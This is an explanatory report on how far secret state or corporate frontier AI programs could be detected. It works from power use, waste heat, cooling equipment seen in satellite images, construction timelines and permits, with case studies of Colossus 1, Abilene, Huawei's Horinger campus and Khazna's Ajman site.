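# What Secret State and Corporate AI Programs Can Hide and What They Cannot

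## The parts of an AI program and the kinds of secrecy

A frontier AI program is an effort to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run such programs, and their products include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A state could also run one, directly or through a company it controls. Every such program needs a great deal of specialised hardware and electricity, and keeps some of its work secret. How much its developers could hide if they tried hard matters to any government that would want to know if a rival was close to something dangerous or decisive.

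A secret program is an AI effort that hides its existence, its location, its purpose or its progress. Hiding any one of these is enough, so a publicly known program can still be secret in important ways.

### What goes in and what comes out

Training is the computation that produces a model. Engineers start with a very large set of more or less random numbers, called weights. Chips run text through the model, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and shift every weight slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this an enormous number of times. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass a test, and the weights change according to how the attempts score. The finished model is a file. Inference means running that file to do work for paying customers or the developer's own researchers.

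Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 500 trillion trillion operations to train. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, calculates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to perform that many. It also estimates that the compute (the computing capacity that goes into training or running AI) used for frontier training grows about fivefold each year.

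An AI program needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, power to run them, and buildings to hold and cool them. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, occupies 875 acres. Epoch AI expects it to cost $32 billion and to take a few thousand workers around two years to build. The research staff is much smaller. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND Corporation working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, counts the people whom developers publicly credited: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 for Google's Gemini.

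Data and algorithms are also inputs, but both are information and take up very little room. Data here means the text, images and recorded work that a model learns from, and algorithms are the methods for training it. Baker and colleagues argue for building any inspection scheme around chips, partly because chips have a much larger physical footprint than stored data and algorithms, and partly because electricity has so many other uses that tracking it would intrude on everyone.

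The outputs are also physically small. They are the model's weights, its test results, and its capabilities, meaning what the model can do. A developer spends tens of billions of dollars on infrastructure visible from orbit, but the resulting model fits on a few disks. Its capabilities show only when somebody uses or tests it, and a developer may hold a model that nobody outside the organization has tried.

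### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

Estimates of a program's size often give the rate at which its sites use electricity, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. One rack of Nvidia's current industry-standard design holds 72 AI chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, which Epoch AI compares to 100 American homes. A megawatt is therefore enough for roughly a thousand homes. A gigawatt is about what the city of Seattle uses on average, and about what the Abilene site will need. Estimates often count only "IT power", the electricity that reaches the computers, and leave out cooling.

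Chips differ a lot in speed, so a count of them is not very informative. The common fix is to convert the count into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a data-center chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds up the theoretical peak speed of all the AI chips at a site, measured in 8-bit operations (low-precision arithmetic common in frontier training) per second, and divides the total by the speed of one H100.

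H100-equivalents (H100e) = total peak operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Computing capacity can be measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that chips totaling roughly 15 million H100e had been delivered worldwide when the group opened its public database of large sites, with about 2.5 million H100e in 13 American data centers. Because the unit measures capacity rather than use, a site with half its chips idle has the same H100e figure as an identical site using all of its chips.

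### Four secrets

Governments have long distinguished between hiding a program's details and hiding its existence. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), the rulebook for the US military's most closely held work, distinguishes "acknowledged" from "unacknowledged" programs. Officials admit that an acknowledged program exists but keep its technologies, materials and techniques classified. They disclose the existence of an unacknowledged program only to people authorised to know about it.

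That division separates a program's existence from everything else about it. For AI, it is more useful to distinguish four things: whether a program exists, where it is, what it is for, and how far it has progressed.

Outsiders may know that AI compute exists without knowing where it is, or they may find a site they did not know existed. Epoch AI can estimate from chip sales how much AI compute operators have installed worldwide, and in 2026 it estimated that its database of sites covered 45% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. It knows the rest exists but not where it is. Most of the rest is probably not hidden, since the database favours large and recent sites, mostly American ones. While looking for one of Meta's data centers in a business park in New Albany, the group also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites that it had not known about.

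Purpose is harder to determine because the equipment is so flexible. The definition in Epoch AI's *Data Centers* allows for companies using the same site to experiment on models, train them or deploy them. Progress is even harder to determine. It means how capable the newest model is, how much of a training run remains and what the tests showed, and all of that information is in files and in the heads of staff.

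A data center in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good example of a site that has lost the first two secrets and kept much of the other two. Musk has posted about Colossus 1 repeatedly, and anyone can buy a satellite picture of it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists 276,000 H100e, 340 MW of IT power, three types of Nvidia chip and a capital cost of $12.9 billion. (Nobody needed the company's accounts for that last figure. It is what you get by multiplying the power by Epoch AI's standard estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt.)

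In May 2026 Anthropic agreed, on undisclosed terms, to take over the site's capacity from SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Musk said his engineers had already moved their training work to a second site, Colossus 2, the trade outlet Capacity reported. Outsiders learned all this from the companies, because a photograph of the roof does not show whose software is running inside.

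It also doesn't show what the software is doing. Anthropic said the deal would let it raise customers' usage limits, which suggests inference, but outsiders can't check. In theory, 276,000 H100e could perform all of Grok 4's training operations in about eleven days at peak speed, or about a month at a third of that, so the site is easily big enough for a 2025-scale training run. Baker and colleagues think a site's power draw may be enough to distinguish development from deployment, but is too coarse for checking finer details, such as what kind of model is in development. There is no sign that either company was running a secret program in Memphis, but if one had been, the program's address would have revealed very little about it.

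### Who is watching

Foreign intelligence services have the widest reach because they need nobody's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the arms-control term "national technical means" for methods that work without the suspected state's consent. These include satellite and infrared imaging, energy monitoring, customs records, the tracking of large payments, and whistleblowers. The paper concludes that these methods can plausibly find large-scale AI infrastructure but are weak against software-level violations and concerted concealment. Spies and hackers could in principle get at the software too, and intelligence services are the only observers here who can pursue the fourth secret without permission. Their findings usually stay classified, however, so third parties have trouble checking them.

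Inspectors and regulators see more, but in fewer places. A local authority that issues permits may learn how many buildings and backup generators a company plans. An inspector with full access could learn much more. Wasil and colleagues imagine visits in which inspectors compare chip serial numbers with a declared inventory, read activity logs, review code and interview staff. Inspectors would need permission to enter and would have to know which sites to visit. In the nuclear field, inspectors and national agencies rely on each other. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own work.

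Public researchers and journalists work from commercial satellite images, permits, company statements and leaks. Some of their work is free to read, like Epoch AI's. The consultancy SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images to follow data centers, but sells the results to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. These observers can publish what they find, which intelligence services rarely do. They also miss things. Epoch AI admits that some sites will be too obscure to find, that sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute, and that rental deals between AI developers and data-center owners are often secret.

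Who counts as an outsider depends on who is keeping the secret. A company has to hide its secret from its own government, which can send inspectors and demand documents, while a state does not have this problem because agencies such as the local permit office are part of the government. Even a legislature can be partly an outsider. Department of Defense rules let the Secretary of Defense waive the standard reports to Congress on certain unacknowledged programs, although Congress retains some oversight.

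### From trace to warning

An observer who wants to know what a rival is doing has to detect a trace of the activity, attribute it to somebody, and interpret it. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next.

Detection means noticing a signature, which is any trace of an activity that an outsider can observe, such as heat or a chip order. Epoch AI describes how it found an Amazon data center in Mississippi. The group read in the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in the state, searched satellite images of Madison County, and found a large patch of freshly cleared land with suitable buildings on it. It confirmed that the site was Amazon's by comparing the buildings with an Amazon data center it had already identified in Indiana. This worked because Amazon's buildings resemble one another and because the newspaper had named the company. It would not work on a builder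 with no known style, and it cannot identify a tenant.

Responsibility is harder to assign when rules or treaties are at stake. If somebody trains a forbidden model in a rented data center, the fault could lie with the customer, the data center's owner, or a government backing either. Baker and colleagues suggest making owners and host states report what happens there. A report would then implicate the customer, and a failure to report would count against whoever was supposed to make it. The proposal is sensible, but it presumes an agreement that obliges people to report.

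Interpretation can fail even when the first two steps succeed. Epoch AI knew that a data center in Wisconsin belonged to Microsoft and had good pictures of it, but misidentified the type of cooling unit. The mistake was easy to catch because Epoch's model then returned 1.5 gigawatts, an absurd figure for a building of that size. A wrong belief about intentions is much harder to catch. Before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, US analysts had repeatedly judged that it was unlikely to start a war soon, because they assumed it needed several years to recover from its war with Iran. The CIA's *Strategic Warning*, a paper on how analysts should handle uncertainty, treats this as a failure of warning that led the agency to change its methods. An observer who is sure that a rival is years behind in AI could make the same error and read each new building as an attempt to catch up.

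Warning is a judgement, reached early enough to act on, that a significant development is under way. It requires all three steps. Wasil and colleagues take "early" to mean before the other side has gained any meaningful advantage. It can be hard to agree on what would be clear enough. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article published by the US Army War College, describes military planners who argued for more than 90 minutes over what an unambiguous warning of war would be and disagreed more at the end than at the start.

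Military thinking about warning also fits AI awkwardly in one respect, the timing of the evidence. A second CIA paper, also called *Strategic Warning*, describes a long-standing idea that the clearest warning comes in the last days and hours before an attack, as evidence of the enemy's final preparations piles up. An AI program is most conspicuous at the start, when crews clear land and install cooling equipment, and the decisive part may be a few months of computation inside a building that has not changed. The amount of warning that construction gives also varies. Abilene's builders planned on about two years, whereas xAI reportedly built Colossus 1 in 122 days. When Anthropic took over that site, there was no construction to watch.

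## Electricity use and waste heat

A finished data center may look the same for years, but its chips use electricity whenever they are working, and nearly all of that electricity leaves the building as heat. Both remain observable long after construction ends, even if the operator keeps the chips' users secret. Power use and heat are a much better guide to a site's size than to its purpose.

### Why computing turns into heat

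A chip computes by switching billions of transistors on and off. Each switch moves a small electric charge through material that resists it, which heats the material. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, because its output is a pattern of charges that holds practically no energy. The energy used by the cooling fans also ends up as heat in the air. A data hall that draws 100 MW must therefore remove very nearly 100 MW of heat for as long as it runs, or its chips will overheat.

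Epoch AI's *AI energy use* attributes about 40% of an AI data center's electricity consumption to its GPUs, the AI chips that do most of the arithmetic. It attributes the rest to the servers' ordinary processors, storage and networking, the switches that connect the servers and the machines that manage them, and the building's cooling, lighting and power conversion losses.

Removing the heat takes conspicuous machinery. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses about 10 kilowatts, which fans and air conditioning can handle. The 100-kilowatt racks now standard in AI need liquid cooling, as Epoch AI explains. Coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes its heat to a loop of water that carries it out of the computer hall. A chiller, which works like a refrigerator, then moves the heat outdoors. Some chillers draw outside air over hot coils. Others warm a second loop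 of water that runs through a cooling tower, where part of it evaporates. An operator could also discharge the hot water into a river, though US law regulates this because it can harm wildlife. All these methods release heat into the outside air or a body of water, so burying the computers would still leave a trace outside.

### From chips to megawatts

The power that a site needs follows from a short formula:

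Power = number of chips × power per chip × overhead

Nvidia rates an H100 chip at up to 700 watts, but its standard eight-chip server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, about 1.8 times the chip's own rating. At that rate, 100,000 H100s need roughly 128 MW, of which the chips themselves account for 70 MW. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, round the total to 130 MW.

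That figure covers only the servers. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to include the other computing equipment, which gives about 148 MW of IT power. It then multiplies that by the site's "peak PUE" (power usage effectiveness, here the capacity of the whole facility divided by its IT capacity). Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, so the whole site would need between 178 and 207 MW. To estimate the power needs of all the AI chips in the world, Epoch AI uses a cruder rule and multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5, which would give 175 MW for 100,000 H100s.

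These are all peak figures. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60–80% of capacity, because chips are sometimes idle and need maintenance. Average power use at this hypothetical site might be anywhere from about 107 to 166 MW. Two estimates of the same site may disagree because they measure different things, such as peak and average power, so it makes sense to check for this before suspecting concealment.

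### Measuring a site from outside

Thermal infrared cameras measure surface temperature. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center may stand out because its chips and cooling run constantly, keeping its temperature within a narrow range all day. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone images to work out when a site started operating and what kind of equipment it has. Infrared is better for detecting that a site is running than for measuring its load, because a cooling tower sheds much of its heat as water vapour and can get rid of many megawatts without becoming very hot.

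Ordinary satellite photographs can also show whether a data centre is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia where the Chinese technology company Huawei owns the AI chips. In several images, the fans on the cooling towers have coloured smears because the blades were moving when the satellite took the picture. In March 2026, condensed vapour was visible above some of the towers on one building. A second building had its towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch concluded that it was not yet fully operational. By May, its fans were turning and cars were parked in front. A third part of the campus lacks the cooling capacity that AI needs, which suggests that it is for more ordinary computing.

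Electrical equipment provides separate evidence. A large site needs a substation to lower the voltage of the incoming supply. In the United States, this usually looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables. In China, a building often covers the substation, but cables still run out of it. Backup generators are another clue because operators often install enough to carry the site's full load. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower, increasingly at the largest sites.

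A utility's own records are better still, because they show how much power each customer uses. They would reveal a customer that takes the same large amount of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that this method depends on the utility's cooperation. A regulator can demand the records of a domestic company. A foreign government would have to steal them or rely on what the grid operator publishes.

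An operator can avoid the utility by generating its own power. Many companies already do this for speed, and OpenAI's site at Abilene was to start on gas turbines and connect to the grid later. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation a relatively straightforward way to defeat power monitoring at any scale. Scher and Thiergart are slightly more cautious, judging that a state could covertly set up hundreds of megawatts, though not easily. They note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, with electrical outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

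Generating its own electricity would make a program harder to detect from utility records, but it would also produce more waste heat to hide. A typical reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity. To supply 130 MW, it would release about 260 MW of waste heat at the power plant, in addition to the 130 MW that comes out of the computers. Gas turbines are also large and stand outdoors. At Abilene, they were among the six sources Epoch AI used to estimate the power of each building.

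### Counting fans

Epoch AI's most useful method needs no records at all. It estimates how much heat a site's cooling equipment can remove, and infers how much power the computers use. Analysts identify the type of equipment in a sharp satellite image, ideally one in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. They count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor space that each unit occupies. Epoch derived the relationship between these features and cooling capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The calculation then runs as follows:

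IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Cooling equipment removes heat from lights and power supplies as well as computers, so a building's cooling capacity lies between its IT power and its total facility power. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and its model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to almost the same capacity. With a peak PUE (the ratio of facility power to IT power) of 1.2, the computers inside would use between about 175 and 210 MW.

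Estimates of a site's power capacity based on its cooling equipment are not always so accurate. The same cooling unit can remove more or less heat depending on its fan speed, according to the technology news site TechSpot. Specifications suggest that true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the figure from Epoch AI's model, so a site it puts at 200 MW could in theory be anywhere from 100 to 400 MW.

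Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Where it had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, its model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, this is not an independent test, because Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference figures, and the largest error was bigger before the adjustment. Epoch's analysis also suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At most of these sites, though, nobody was trying to mislead people studying satellite images.

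The method fails for some buildings even though nobody designed them to deceive. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI leaves this design out of its cooling model and expects it to become less practical as racks use more power. A secret program might still use the design and spread its chips more thinly, despite the inconvenience. Scher and Thiergart note that air alone can cool some H100s, and expect a state could hide the remaining differences in cooling equipment fairly easily.

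An accurate estimate of a site's power use can still produce a poor estimate of its computing capacity, because power use per H100e varies between sites. According to Epoch AI's 2026 figures, Abilene has 1,019,000 H100e on 824 MW of IT power, or about 0.81 kilowatts per H100e. Huawei's Horinger campus has 81,000 H100e on 170 MW, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. An observer who knew only that a site used 100 MW could therefore put its capacity anywhere from 48,000 to 123,000 H100e. That range is wider than the usual error in the power estimate, and more images of the cooling fans would do little to narrow it.

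### Will better chips make the power disappear?

The main objection to relying on power use to find hidden programs is that chips need less power each year for the same work. A program with 500,000 H100e, nearly twice the capacity of Colossus 1, would draw about 650 MW if its servers used H100s, about as much as a city. Scher and Thiergart use an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year, which compounds to nearly 17 times over six years (1.6⁶ ≈ 16.8). Servers with chips six years newer than the H100 would therefore do the same work on about 39 MW, about as much as a fairly ordinary data center draws.

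That rate looks too high. Scher and Thiergart credit it to Epoch AI, but Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a lower rate, and its overview of AI energy use still put the rate at roughly 40% in 2026. At 40% a year, hardware would become about 7.5 times as efficient over six years, and the program would need 86 MW.

Recent sites provide a rough check on this. Abilene and Colossus 2 run mainly on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the company announced about two years after the H100. The sites use 0.81 and 0.85 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, compared with about 1.48 for H100s on the same accounting. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8, or just over 30% a year. The comparison covers only peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so it misses any gains from other sources.

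NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* claims a far larger gain, with a newer Blackwell system delivering up to 25 times the performance per watt of the H100's generation on the latest leading open models. This is a seller's best case, and it applies to running finished models rather than to the peak operations that H100e measures. Still, a program that mainly runs an existing model might save more power than the 40% trend implies.

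| Hardware for 500,000 H100e | Power | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 650 MW | Servers |
| H100s | 740 MW | All IT equipment |
| Blackwell-era sites (Abilene, Colossus 2) | 405–425 MW | All IT equipment |
| Huawei chips, as at Horinger | 1,050 MW | All IT equipment |
| Chips six years newer than the H100, improving 40% a year | 86 MW | Servers |
| Chips six years newer than the H100, improving 60% a year | 39 MW | Servers |

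The objection also assumes that the secret program can get the newest chips. The most efficient chips come from a few suppliers, who know their largest customers. US export rules also bar sales of high-end AI chips to many countries. A program trying to avoid attention may have to use older chips or whatever its own country produces.

Horinger shows the risk of the second option. At its current efficiency, 500,000 H100e would need over a gigawatt, more than the same capacity in H100s. Empty racks could explain some of the gap, because Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of the places hold equipment. Even if the power figure were for full racks, correcting for that would leave about 1.6 kilowatts per H100e, still slightly worse than the H100. Epoch doesn't expect the campus to become more efficient soon. It projects that a building with newer Huawei chips would add 37,000 H100e and 135 MW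 in 2028.

The second catch is that training frontier models takes more and more power. Epoch AI reports that the power needed was doubling every year as of 2025, despite better chips, and that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A program trying to keep up with its rivals therefore needs more power each year. The savings do help a program with a fixed target, such as matching an existing model, so the objection is serious in that case.

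### What the load does not reveal

A large, steady power load is weak evidence of AI, even when an outsider can measure it accurately, because aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW, the largest at up to 500 MW. Pictures of the site help, because a smelter doesn't look like a data center. Very dense cooling in a data center makes AI more likely, but it doesn't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

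In principle, training and inference should use power differently. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips compute each step together and then exchange results before starting the next, so their power use can rise and fall in unison, sometimes within seconds. Power use for inference depends more on demand, which tends to drop at night where the customers live.

An outsider may be unable to use these patterns. Hourly utility readings average out swings that last a few seconds, so detecting them requires a sensor at or near the site. The operator can also fill quiet hours with other work, which removes the daily cycle. Later stages of training are also harder to distinguish from inference, because the model spends much of that time running inference to attempt tasks.

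Scher and Thiergart judge that it is probably difficult to tell what chips are doing from measurements such as power use when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the observer. They think it could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then record the measurements that known tasks produce on those particular machines. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about using power draw to distinguish development from deployment, but they also assume that the operator has agreed to cooperate. Neither proposal would help someone monitor a hostile state by satellite.

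Power is more reliable for ruling things out. A site that draws 10 MW cannot be running 100,000 H100s at full speed. If an operator has promised to switch its chips off, inspectors could check by measuring the supply to the site, any generation there and possibly its heat. They could also look for undeclared chips by comparing the site's metered power use with what the declared chips should use. Scher and Thiergart warn that this comparison gets difficult when a site mixes old chips with new ones, or AI with other computing.

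### Where the signature fades

Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold for reliable detection at about 10 MW, which they treat as equivalent to 10,000 H100e. A site of that size needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant, although its computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are unusual on small buildings. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger ones.

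A site a tenth of that size, with 1,000 H100e drawing about 1 MW, can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 H100e fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, and its 100 kW load is normal for a medium-sized business with a lot of refrigeration. Utilities and analysts studying satellite images would have little reason to notice it.

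The 10 MW line rests on thin evidence, largely from one open research project, Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centers in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those, ranging from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort, or the classified methods of an intelligence agency, might find smaller sites. They also say the line is based on the assumption that nobody is hiding anything. If somebody is, they think sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

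If the limit stays near 10 MW, the amount of computing possible below it will grow. Servers using that much power can hold about 7,700 H100s. With chips six years newer and energy efficiency improving 40% a year, they could provide nearly 58,000 H100e. The 500,000 H100e program would still exceed the limit if it stayed in one place, whether it used 86 MW or the objection's 39 MW. A satellite would probably identify the site as a data center, but its power use would not distinguish it as secret among the hundreds of other data centers of at least 10 MW.

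## Construction sites, permits and satellite images

A large data center is easiest to study before it opens. For a year or more, crews move earth and lift equipment into place in plain view, and in many countries the builder must file documents describing what it plans to put there. Outsiders get most of their early warning then, although some of the fastest builders have skipped the most visible stages.

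### How much notice each stage gives

The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages that an analyst can follow from above: site clearing, hall layout, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of the cooling plant and substations, and commissioning, when the operator brings the equipment into service. Images of the early stages leave the most time to act but provide the least information. Cleared land shows only that somebody plans to build. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of racks a hall will hold. Cooling units and generators arrive late, and they help distinguish a data center from a warehouse, which also has a huge flat roof but has lorries and loading bays around its edges.

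Anyone can follow the early stages of construction for free. Low-resolution satellite images are available roughly every three days, according to Epoch AI, although clouds spoil some of them. Images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels ten metres across, can show cleared ground and new roofs but not fans. Sharp commercial images are available less regularly and cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, according to the Federation.

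At OpenAI's Abilene site, land clearing began in June 2024 and the first building shell was complete by December, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects. The developer, Crusoe, applied for an air permit for its gas turbines in January 2025, and the first 200 MW were operational that September. Huawei's Horinger campus took longer. Epoch AI dates the start of clearing there to October 2023. An image from 24 February 2025 shows Building 1 structurally complete, and its fans were turning by 11 June.

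| What an observer could see | Abilene, first two buildings | Horinger, Building 1 | Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | 15 months' notice | 20 months' notice | Not needed |
| Building complete from outside | 9 months | 3.5 months | Already there |
| Application for turbine permit | 8 months | No date | No date |
| First mobile generators arrive | No date | No date | 4 months |

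These intervals are a poor guide to when other buildings will start operating. In the same February image of Horinger, Building 4 was also complete apart from several cooling towers, yet Epoch AI did not consider it fully operational until May 2026, almost 15 months later. A forecast based on Building 1's schedule would have been wrong by nearly a year. For American sites, Epoch assumes that computing starts 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if cooling or power is still missing. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) listed four buildings with roofs but no confirmed activity, on a site with 421 MW of IT power. The site has since reached 824 MW, so in that case the finished roofs were a good sign of coming capacity.

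Builders are getting faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) reviews 138 American projects due to open in 2025 and finds that the median build was five months shorter than older planning models assumed. SynMax sells satellite monitoring, so it has an interest in telling planners their models are out of date, but it gives a specific example of extreme speed. Meta began clearing one site in late April 2025, had structures up by 22 June, and installed clusters of AI chips in climate-controlled tents while the concrete for the permanent buildings was still curing. This speed was unusual for Meta, whose 11 projects took longer than the industry average.

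The electricity company may know about a project before anyone clears land. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that a building shell takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets, while the national average wait for power is four years. A builder that brings its own turbines can skip that wait, but then the electricity company doesn't get this early notice.

Announcements cause the opposite problem of overstating capacity, because many projects open late or not at all. SynMax counted nearly 600 projects, totalling over 30 GW, that were supposed to open in 2026. By April it expected around 200 to open, totalling about 10 GW. On those figures, a government that counted every announced project would overestimate its rivals' new capacity about threefold. Capacity can also be slow to follow once land is cleared. Crews began work on a second Texas site for OpenAI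 in August 2025, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* still showed no computing capacity there the following July.

### Khazna's site in Ajman

The Federation's first case study compares a company's statements with satellite images. In October 2024 Khazna, the largest data center builder in the Middle East and North Africa, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The study uses Google Earth and Sentinel-2 images of the site taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

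The first image, from 3 May 2024, shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, with a housing development going up to the east. Nobody could have told from this that a data center was coming. Khazna said on 15 October that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports the claim. It shows the outline of the site and a dark line across it. A sharper image from November shows that the line is the start of a road.

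The satellite images fit Khazna's next claim less well. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows bare ground where part of the foundation should have been. Eighteen days is very little time to finish a foundation and put up a steel frame. Later images are stronger evidence against the claim, because they show the metal frame only nearing completion on 22 August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

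Khazna first promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it pushed the date for the initial phase back to December 2026. The Federation considers the later date much more realistic, since most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

Khazna had commercial reasons to appear ahead of schedule, and anyone who believed the company would have expected the site more than a year too early. People running a secret program would want to understate their progress or hide the program entirely. Satellite images could expose that deception too, but only if somebody was looking at the right place, and Khazna had announced the Ajman project.

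### xAI's turbines in Memphis

The second study uses an image of Colossus 1 from 19 October 2025 that shows three substations. The local utility had already published figures for two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third is about as large as the 150 MW one, so the Federation's analyst inferred that it could supply a similar amount. The utility's statements support this inference. xAI was receiving 150 MW in May 2025 and had asked for 150 MW more, and the utility was building a substation to supply it. The inference was sound, but it depended on a published figure for a similar substation nearby.

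The images added more in the case of the gas turbines, because the permits did not match the number on site. According to the Federation, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. Aerial photographs taken in spring 2025 for the Southern Environmental Law Center showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began dismantling the extra turbines. It obtained approval for 15 permanent ones in July, and 12 are visible in the October satellite image.

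The Federation calls the 35 turbines a clear violation of xAI's permission, while Epoch AI notes that xAI may have installed turbines before it had any permits. Either way, an official who relied on the paperwork would have missed at least 20 turbines. The Federation argues that satellite images could have exposed them as well as the flight did. That is probably right, but someone would still have had to suspect a discrepancy and pay for the images.

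The company put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that it may have done this to get faster approval. Transmission lines carry the power to the data center, according to Cleanview. A search limited to permits in Tennessee, where the computers are, would have missed the power plant.

### How much Epoch AI has found

Both of the Federation's case studies started from a known address. The Federation doubts that analysts could reliably find large data centers from satellite images alone, because the buildings vary so much and can look generic. Epoch AI's survey therefore relies mostly on text to find new sites, starting with company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other people's databases. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch's data, adds the queues of projects waiting to connect to the grid. If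 these sources give only a city or county, Epoch searches images of the area. If that fails, it uses AI tools to look for documents with a more precise address.

Permits are especially useful because they describe plans as well as existing buildings. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and Epoch AI often finds blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name in the applications. Local rules vary, and some governments put nothing online. Chinese sites can also leave public records. A local government announced that Building 2 at Horinger had passed a completion filing in September 2026, and Epoch used the announcement to estimate when the building would open.

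When the database launched in November 2025, its 13 American sites held about 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI. That was the share Epoch had listed, though it is easy to misread as the share being hidden. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported the figure correctly, despite its headline. By September 2026, coverage had risen to 44% across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest coverage figure is 45%, and the list has grown to 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power.

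Coverage tripled in a year, largely because Epoch extended its search to more sites and countries. Much of the compute missing at launch was therefore unlisted rather than concealed. The compute that remains unlisted could still include a large secret program. A program with 500,000 H100e would be about 3% of the compute delivered by late 2025, far less than the uncertainty in Epoch's coverage estimate, so subtracting the listed sites from the total would not be enough alone to reveal it.

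Epoch's list leaves out planned sites where construction has not started, and it is less complete outside the United States. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government, which counted more than 250 AI data centers built or announced in China by mid-2024, well over twice the number on Epoch's list for the whole world. The comparison is loose, because Epoch concentrates on large sites and many announced projects may never open. Still, the Chinese count came from an official source, so a site's absence from Epoch's list is very weak evidence that somebody is hiding it.

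### Keeping the owner's name off a site

A company can hide its connection to a visible construction site. Developers sometimes buy land through shell companies with unfamiliar names. They may also ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements that forbid them to name the company or discuss its plans. The land purchase and building permit may then be public while the company behind them stays unknown.

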